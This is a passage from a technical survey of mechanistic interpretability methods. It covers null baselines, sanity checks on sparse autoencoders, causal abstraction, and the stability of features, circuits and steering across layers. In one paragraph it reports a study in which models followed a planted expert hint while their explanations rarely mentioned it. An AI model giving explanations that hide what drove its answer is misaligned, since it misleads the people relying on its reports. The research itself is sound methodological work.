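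### Choosing a null

Researchers can randomise different parts of a network or an analysis, and each choice answers a different question.

| What changes | What stays | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights become random | The architecture and the text | Whether the result requires any training |
| All layers become random | The trained embeddings | Whether the layers add to what the token vectors contain |
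| One block of layers becomes random | The rest of the trained model | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| A random rotation of the activations at one layer | Their lengths and the angles between them | Whether the result depends on the particular directions that later layers read |
| An earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training) replaces the final model | Whatever the model had learned by then | Whether the result is specific to the finished model |
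| The concept labels are in random order | The trained model and its activations | Whether the method would also fit meaningless labels |

Rotating the activations is no use for testing a linear probe. If R rotates the activations h, applying R to the probe's weights w as well gives (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so a retrained probe can be exactly as accurate as before. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single neurons, or for testing interventions, because the later layers were trained on unrotated activations.

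A network with fully random weights is a poor comparison for steering because it writes gibberish and can't produce calm replies. A null for a causal claim has to keep the trained model and remove only the concept. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of null matters. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's choice internally while explaining their answers.

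In the strongest case, a direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so at most about two fifths of the effect can depend on which answer the expert named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the model's use of this cue is "not established", because the model could use the cue through some other direction or component.

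Cost is not much of an obstacle to such controls. Rotating activations, redrawing one block or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the language model.

### SAEs on random transformers

SAEs raise the same problem with labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

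- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label and then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in an excerpt activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the version given noise as input scored near chance. Random models did relatively worse at the smallest sizes. On measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, the trained and random models were also mostly closer to each other than to the noise version.

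A model with random weights and consistent words gave features that were easy to label, but a model with trained weights and inconsistent words did not. The label scores therefore seem to depend more on regularities in the text than on what the model learned.

There was a difference in what the features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using its entropy:

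entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active only on "calm" has entropy 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has entropy 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth, so many of those features responded to just one or a few tokens. But high entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, because the noise version had high entropy too.

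A simple calculation suggests why SAEs find features in random networks. If each activation h is a sum of a few directions, h = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE can still find the new directions. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes made the data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or making the data look sparser matters more in real transformers.

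They conclude that a high average label score is not enough evidence of learned computation. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, and they observe that features from trained models are more complex. It would be worth checking whether an SAE feature labelled "calm" responds to calm scenes or only to the token "calm".

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the directions at random values, another let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and a third fixed the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with one common type of SAE, averaged over three training runs.

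| SAE | Variation reconstructed | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature, where guessing would give about 0.5. Causal editing measures whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Labels for features whose directions were near a random start were nearly as accurate as labels for features from fully trained SAEs, at 0.88 against 0.90.

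Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs. However, their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does as well on all of them. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models, three layers and two types of SAE.

The editing scores also make more sense measured from 0.5 than from 0. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline reconstructed none of the variation and still scored 0.485, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. In the table, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the one with fully random directions scores only 0.05 above.

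The baseline that does match on editing is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. If a direction starts at u, and a true feature f is at right angles to it, the SAE may still learn

d = 0.8u + 0.6f

A cosine of 0.6 with the true feature means training can put a good deal of real information into the direction. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the cosine with the true feature at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The objection therefore weakens their result without removing it. They present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and recommend training these baselines alongside any new design.

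### Systems with a known answer

A method that never reported anything would pass every test on a random network, so researchers also need to test the method on a positive control, a system whose mechanism they know or have planted. Liu and Chen's planted pathways were a positive control for detectors of hidden pathways.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, generated in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions; one of those three matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each activation, recovered 99.9%.

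When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. So an SAE could miss a rare concept and still reconstruct activations well. TopK's advantage may be limited to the artificial data, since random baselines remained competitive with it on Gemma.

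*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), includes a transformer trained to contain a particular circuit, so methods that look for circuits can be checked against a known answer. Each method scores the model's components by importance. Random scores gave an AUC of 0.44 and the best method 0.81, so even the best method ranked a component outside the circuit above one inside it about one time in five.

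Nobody knows the true circuit in the benchmark's ordinary models, so it measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers, and "nothing" means an empty circuit. The benchmark tests circuits of several sizes and reports their overall distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, random circuits in GPT-2 scored 0.75.

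High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right parts. In the results that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one method had a distance of 0.03 on the name task, where lower is better, but scored only 0.71 on the known circuit, where higher is better. Another did much worse on the name task, at 0.29, and better on the known circuit, at 0.78. The scores come from different models, so this is only suggestive. The shared task was an open competition on the benchmark, and three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits. The best distance on the name task in GPT-2 improved from 0.03 to 0.02, but Arad and colleagues list no scores on the known circuit for the new methods, so the reported gains are in reproducing behaviour.

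The benchmark's other track is closer to concept features. It tests how well a method locates the part of an activation that carries a variable the model is supposed to compute. The score depends on whether patching that part changes the output as expected if it carries the variable. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best and that SAE features did no better than the activation's individual coordinates. In the shared task, one team improved on these results with nonlinear maps.

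This track scores a method by whether its patches produce the expected output, not by whether it correctly identifies where or how the model holds the variable. So a direction that works through a hidden pathway could get full marks, and DAS is prone to finding such directions. Flexible maps can also make even a random network appear to implement a given algorithm. A stricter benchmark would run each method on a model with a planted variable and on a copy with random weights, and give credit only for finding the variable in the first.

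## Could a different explanation pass the same tests?

Even when a method finds planted variables and reports nothing on random networks, its explanation of a language model may not be the only one that passes the tests. If an incompatible explanation also passes, the tests don't show that the first one describes how the model works. This problem is easiest to see in causal abstraction, a framework that defines exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

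### Matching a network to an algorithm

The researcher starts with a high-level algorithm, which is a set of variables that each depend on the input or on earlier variables. A map then links the network to the algorithm by turning the activations at a layer into new coordinates and assigning some of those coordinates to each variable. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can change a coordinate and turn the result back into activations.

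To test the match, the researcher performs an interchange intervention. They run the algorithm on one input, the base, but give one variable the value it has on another input, the source. They make the corresponding change in the network by copying the matching coordinates from the source run into the base run. If the algorithm describes the network well, both should give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which they do.

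Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task about two pairs of items. The network receives four items and should answer "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

answer = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks the left pair and does everything else in a single step. A third copies the first item and works out the answer from the copy and the other three items. All three are right on every input, so we can't tell them apart from their ordinary behaviour, but we can with interchange interventions. The table uses (A, A, B, B), for which the answer is "true", as the base and (C, C, D, E) as the source.

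| Variable copied from the source | Value in the base | Value in the source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the left pair equal? | Yes | Yes | True |
| Is the right pair equal? | Yes | No | False |
| First item | A | C | False |

Copying the first item gives (C, A, B, B), whose left pair is unequal. If the network still answers "true" after an experimenter copies some coordinates, those coordinates do not function as the first item. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50% on this task.

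### When the map can be anything

How demanding this test is depends on the map. DAS, the method that found the hidden pathway in GPT-2's MLP, in effect rotates the activations, so its map is linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. The proof assumes that:

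- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, an activation still identifies the whole input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variable from it, store its value in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the coordinates might represent "the input was (A, A, B, B) and its right pair is unequal". No input produces that combination, so the inverse map can send it to any activation that makes the later layers output "false". The network therefore only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

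### Three kinds of map

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a small network that had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the two-pairs task almost perfectly. They compared the identity map, which uses the neurons as they are, with a linear map and a non-linear one (an invertible neural network).

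The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, IIA for the two algorithms that check pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the pair variables are in the earlier layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where those variables are. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

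The algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, which seems to contradict the theorem. The non-linear map was probably too small to represent the very complicated function that the proof describes. When trained on 1,000 examples, the map fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never passed 55%, even on the training data.

The same team tested Pythia language models on the task from the GPT-2 experiments, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger of four model sizes learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also matched the two trained models that hadn't learned the task, though less accurately. These results go beyond the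 theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to show the ability around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

### How to restrict the map

One response is to control for the map's complexity, for instance by allowing only linear maps or by reporting IIA for maps of several sizes. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can memorise the answers instead of revealing what the model represents. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Even a linear map isn't a complete safeguard, as the hidden pathways found with DAS show. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher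 than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

A second response is to require that the map generalise. Ordinary held-out examples are too weak a test, since the non-linear maps scored over 80% on new inputs to random networks. Sutter and colleagues also tried a stricter split, training the maps on one set of names and testing them on another. No map then worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the random network therefore seems to have depended on the particular names. This result comes from one model and one way of splitting the data, but it shows that a computational null can be useful again once the test is hard enough.

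The third response is to justify the limit by how the model encodes information. If there is independent evidence that a concept has a linear representation, a linear map is the right tool. But a researcher who assumes linearity to run the analysis can't then cite a high IIA as evidence for it. A linear account also isn't enough for some concepts, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Sutter and colleagues lean towards a linear account of the name task because the linear map's IIA matches the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally.

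Generalisation seems the most useful of the three because it doesn't require researchers to know the right form of the map in advance. It works best with a complexity limit that they fix before seeing the results.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

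They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted the activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms matched, in 159 ways altogether.

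A single neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The interpretations of later neurons have to fit the cut-off the researcher chooses, which rules out some combinations but can leave many.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, though adding gates beyond four made no clear further difference. Language models perform many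 tasks, so they may be more constrained than the XOR network, but nobody can list their explanations to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of substantially different explanations. The search counts a circuit with a useless connection added as a second circuit if its answers stay the same. The choice between AND and OR arises partly because the method treats a neuron with three levels of activity as a two-valued gate. The circuit test also checks only whether a part can do the task alone, not whether the whole network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would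 be enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Dictionaries that change with size

An SAE's dictionary is also an explanation, since it is a proposed list of the units that make up the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a list could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of units that don't divide further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

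The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such unmatched entries to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed.

The larger dictionaries had a different defect, which was that many of their entries combined several features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six entries and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations and activate only one. Training rewards the second arrangement because it is sparser, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

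Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke an "Einstein" entry down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts that the second SAE learned resembled the entries of similarly sized SAEs trained directly on the activations. But it explained only about 55% of the variation among the directions, so many entries probably contain something that these parts don't capture.

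A calm feature could change in the same way. A small dictionary might have one entry for calm, while a larger one might have separate entries for calm people, calm seas and calm instructions in an emergency. Steering with the single entry and steering with one of the separate entries would be different experiments, though both entries might be labeled "calm".

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

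Researchers can report and defend their choice of dictionary size, but an SAE's entries also depend on the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers. They paired the entries of two SAEs to maximize similarity, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's corresponding direction. Two SAEs with about 32,000 entries each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

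The unshared entries were harder to label on average, but many had accurate labels, such as definite articles in formal and legal language or abbreviated place names in legal citations. A researcher who finds an entry with a convincing label therefore can't assume that another training run would produce it too.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is much higher agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

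Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries responded less often, and mostly to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Entries were also more stable for a trained GPT-2 than for a random one, where few reappeared from run to run, although the entries' labels could still score well.

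The unstable entries didn't recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The team showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time. Within the plane, they found different directions in different runs, so those entries reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

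In GPT-2 this shared region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions, so knowing it does little to locate a particular feature. The artificial example doesn't prove that real unstable entries arise in the same way. Because all the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, these results don't show how much a different sample of text would change the dictionary.

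Stability does not prove that an SAE's entries are correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, if sparsity favors a "blue square" entry, every run may learn one. In the same study, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable entries, but they also reconstructed less of the variation than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity (0.83 against 0.89).

### Circuits that change with the sample

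Claims about wiring have a similar problem. To find a circuit in a language model, researchers commonly estimate how much each connection matters on many prompts, average the results and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure under small changes, using three models and three standard tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

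overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Redrawing the prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, gave an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 at that level. The overlap was 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, which covered all but one of the tasks. Redrawing with repeats leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which may be why it gave the least stable results.

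Changes of method could matter more. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one version of the procedure found a circuit of 28 connections. Changing how it averaged the scores and what it patched in gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Because they differ in size, the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 had been shared. They disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either.

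Much of the other variation is weaker evidence of rival explanations, because many of the circuits were poor. On the name task, the circuits found in this model gave a different answer from the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts. When none of the circuits reproduces the behaviour, their differences show that the procedure is unreliable, not that several explanations are correct. Méloux and colleagues similarly note that unstable results are expected if the data can't single out one circuit, but could also come from small samples or from the approximations that fast methods use.

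Part of the variation comes from the model's behaviour. When the team measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small without approximation, a typical connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

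### Does a rival defeat a mechanistic claim?

For a pragmatist, two explanations that predict and control a model equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If rival accounts of a network made the same predictions about every possible experiment, it would be hard to object to using either. But most rivals have matched only on the experiments run so far. The three algorithms for the two-pairs task give the same answers until someone swaps a variable. Finding a rival is therefore a reason to design an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results, just as texts that are calm but rude can separate calm from politeness.

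Where no such experiment is available, the defensible claim is whatever the fitting explanations have in common, and how much they share varies widely. With unrestricted maps, the algorithms that fit share little more than the network's inputs and outputs, so the mechanistic claim fails. The OR and AND explanations of the neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 share something more informative, which is that the neuron becomes more active as more inputs are true. For circuits, the common part is the set of connections that appear in nearly every resampled search, provided that they reproduce the behaviour on their own.

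Some claims about a calm direction don't depend on the SAE dictionary. Suppose a soothing text makes a reply five points calmer, and patching along a particular direction accounts for three of those points. That measurement is still valid if no other SAE contains the direction. But in that case the researcher can't claim that calm is one of the model's own units, or that no other direction would have worked.

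To find out how much to weaken the claim, the researcher can train several SAEs from different seeds, or compute the difference of means from separate halves of the stories, and repeat the patching experiment with each direction. If the directions are nearly the same, the claim can be about a single direction. If they differ but have similar effects, a claim about the small subspace they span is safer, but the researcher needs to test it by patching that whole subspace. If the effects differ widely, the first result probably depended on which direction the researcher found.

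## Should the effect appear at every layer?

A calm direction that holds up across new seeds and new samples of stories may still come from a single layer. It seems natural to ask for the same result at other layers, which could mean any of three things. Neighbouring layers might share one direction. The concept might be present at many layers, in directions that change from layer to layer. Or an intervention might have an equal effect at every layer. Real mechanisms often satisfy the first two, but there is little reason to expect the third.

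### The same direction at neighbouring layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference of means at one layer is the previous layer's difference plus whatever the new layer contributed:

d_ℓ = d_(ℓ−1) + (mean output of layer ℓ on calm texts − mean output on other texts)

Suppose the calm direction d is (3, 4) at layer 10. If layer 11 contributes (1, 0), the new direction is (4, 4), and its cosine with the old one is 0.99. A larger contribution, such as (4, −3), would give (7, 1) and a cosine of 0.71. High similarity between neighbouring layers follows from the architecture whenever a layer adds little about calm, so it doesn't count as an independent replication. A drop in similarity is more informative, because it shows where a layer added something new.

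An added direction can persist through many layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the middle layers of the model it examined carried an added direction forward in its original coordinates, but a direction added in the bottom two layers was mostly lost before the output.

### The same concept in changing directions

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, explain why one concept may need several directions. For example, after "The man I saw yesterday", a model should continue with "is", not "are". They hypothesised that the vector for "man" starts with a direction for singular nouns. An attention head turns this into a different vector in its own smaller space and copies it to the position of "yesterday". The head's output matrix then turns it into a third direction, which raises the scores of singular verbs.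 All three represent "singular", but a probe trained on one could fail on the others.

Their experiments on Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B support part of this account. Removing "plural" features from the subject made the models predict singular verbs, and adding them did the reverse. "Singular" features had less effect, so the models seem to mark plurals and treat singular as the default. Pythia-70M also had features that were active on plural nouns but did not affect the verb.

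### Why a mechanism has a depth profile

In a hypothetical model, layer 8 writes a calm feature onto the tokens of the user's message. An attention head in layer 14 copies it to the end of the prompt, and later layers use it to determine word choice. No other component reads the feature from the message tokens, and it is never erased. The table shows the results that experiments on the message tokens would give.

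| Experiment | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the calm direction | Finds nothing | Finds calm | Finds calm |
| Steering | Makes the reply calmer | Makes the reply calmer | No effect |
| Ablation | No effect | Makes the reply less calm | No effect |
| Patching in whole activations from a soothing text | Makes the reply calmer | Makes the reply calmer | No effect |

Steering works at layer 5 because the added vector stays in the residual stream until layer 14 reads it. Ablation at layer 5 does nothing because the feature isn't written until layer 8. At layer 17 the feature is still readable, but changing it there has no effect because layer 14, the only layer that uses it, has already run. The same mechanism therefore produces three different layer profiles across the four experiments, and an equal effect at every layer would be evidence against it.

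Researchers usually measure such a profile by patching one layer at a time. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports the share of the gap between two prompts that each patch recovers:

R = (patched − base) / (donor − base)

Each term is the difference between the scores of two candidate answers. The study counts a changed answer only if the two candidates keep at least 0.30 of the total probability, which excludes patches that merely break the output.

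### Clinical concepts: readable throughout, steerable in places

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found such a contrast between reading and steering. They tested 11 Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 8,617 hospital discharge notes that medical coders had assigned to 17 broad disease categories. The best single SAE feature for a category separated its notes from the rest almost equally well from the earliest layers onward. At the best depth, the AUC was 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma family.

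For steering, they asked each model to pick the category and added the category's direction at the last token of the prompt. They tried every layer and ten strengths, chose the best setting on half the notes and tested it on the other half. The table gives results for the five Qwen-family models and two of the six Gemma-family models.

| Model | Best layer | Strength | Probability of the right answer | Gain from steering |
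|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 0.376 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 10 | 0.465 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.581 | 0.041 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 100 | 0.496 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 100 | 0.553 | 0.001 |

The best layers for steering are at roughly 60–85% of the depth in Qwen models, but between layers 2 and 11 in Gemma models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the strength moved the probability of the right answer by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others where the category was about equally readable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best where the model is turning its internal result into an answer.

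The design allows other explanations. The study measured readability on activations averaged over the whole note but steered only at the last token. In the imaginary model above, those two places would have different profiles even with a single mechanism. The steering strengths were also fixed rather than scaled to the activation norm, so a push of 30 was relatively larger in early layers, and the layers with the 0.283 swing come earlier than those with the 0.022 swing. Since the best gain in this model was 0.069, at least 0.21 of the larger swing must be a fall in the right answer's probability, which could partly be general damage to the model.

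The Gemma profile is weaker still. All six models did best at the highest strength tested, 100. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the typical contrast between categories had a length of 667 at the layer used for a later experiment, compared with 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of 100 is only 15% of Gemma's contrast, so the early layers may have given the best results only because activations there are small enough for a push of that size to matter. In the later experiment, a push scaled to 55% of the contrast changed 118 of 1,624 written diagnoses in Gemma, compared with 13 for a fixed strength that had worked in Qwen.

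### Languages: the profile depends on the direction of change

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring steering strength in multiples of the typical gap between two languages at each layer. The study covers seven models. At each layer, Srivastav found the main axes along which activations vary and used the one that best separated the languages. The table shows where steering worked best in the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B.

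| Change | Most effective layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17–23, with a dip near 12 | 99.4% Chinese characters at layer 18 |
| Chinese to English | Much of the network | Chinese characters fall from 89.0% to 0.3% at layer 18 |
| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | Classified as Spanish with a score of 1.000 at layer 17 |
| Spanish to English | 12–17 | Almost entirely English in several settings |

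A random push of equal size at layer 18 produced only 2.7% Chinese characters from English prompts. The best layers were different in the other models. Srivastav counted an output as successful if it was in the target language and not too repetitive. In Qwen 3.5-9B, steering from English to Chinese succeeded in 6.6% of outputs across the sweep, and steering from Chinese to English succeeded in 82.5%.

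Steering towards English and steering towards Chinese use the same axis with opposite signs, so their different profiles across layers must come from how later layers process the push, not from where the model represents language. English seems to be a fallback. Some larger Qwen models drifted towards English even under random pushes, so steering towards English may only need to disrupt Chinese.

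The effect of ablation varied differently across layers. Setting the language reading to its average in the early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B had little effect on Chinese replies, but doing so at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. We would expect this if later layers kept rewriting the language signal.

The dip near layer 12 is harder to interpret. Srivastav chose a new axis at each layer, so the one at layer 12 may be a poor choice. Steering layer 12 with the axis from layer 11 would help distinguish a poor axis from a real change in the computation. High scores near the output also need careful interpretation, because strong late steering produced repetitive or otherwise degraded text in all 20 full sweeps, typically from about 75% of the depth onward.

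Even within one model, the layers at which an effect appears can depend on the trait and the direction. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and used the resulting change in activations as a direction. They could detect the preference at all 28 layers, but adding the direction to the original model made it mention owls only from layer 21 onward. Earlier work had steered other traits in this model at layers 16 and 20. The added vector was also very large, at 0.93 of the average norm at layer 26, so a smaller one might produce a different pattern across layers.

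### From a profile to a mechanism

The layers where an effect appears are stronger evidence for a mechanism when the mechanism predicts their order. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studies tasks that need an intermediate result before the final one. Steering the intermediate result worked in the middle layers, and steering the final result worked in later layers. Separate causal tests had located each result in the same layers where steering it worked.

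To turn a profile for calm into a mechanism, a researcher could work outward from the layers where the direction matters:

1. **Find what writes it.** Ablating the components that contribute most to the calm reading should lower it, and the reply should become less calm.
2. **Find what reads it.** Change the calm reading for one later component at a time.
3. **Block the link.** Change the writer again while holding its connection to the reader at its original value. If the change normally makes the reply 3 points calmer but only 1 point calmer with the link blocked, two thirds of the effect runs through that link.
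4. **Predict a new result.** If a head at layer 14 is the only reader, editing the message tokens after that layer should do nothing.

Blocking matters because a writer and a reader can both be important without being directly connected. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), replacing the output of the first MLP changed how a much later head attended to a repeated word. The direct connection between them carried none of that change, so the influence must pass through components the experiments didn't identify.

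Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each component affects later ones, don't replace these tests. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such a graph doesn't show what function connects the components. Gradient-based estimates can also be too small, for example when a head's attention is already almost entirely on one token.

### Tracing grammatical number through a model

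Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed such a chain in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0. The model had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Their circuit has three stages:

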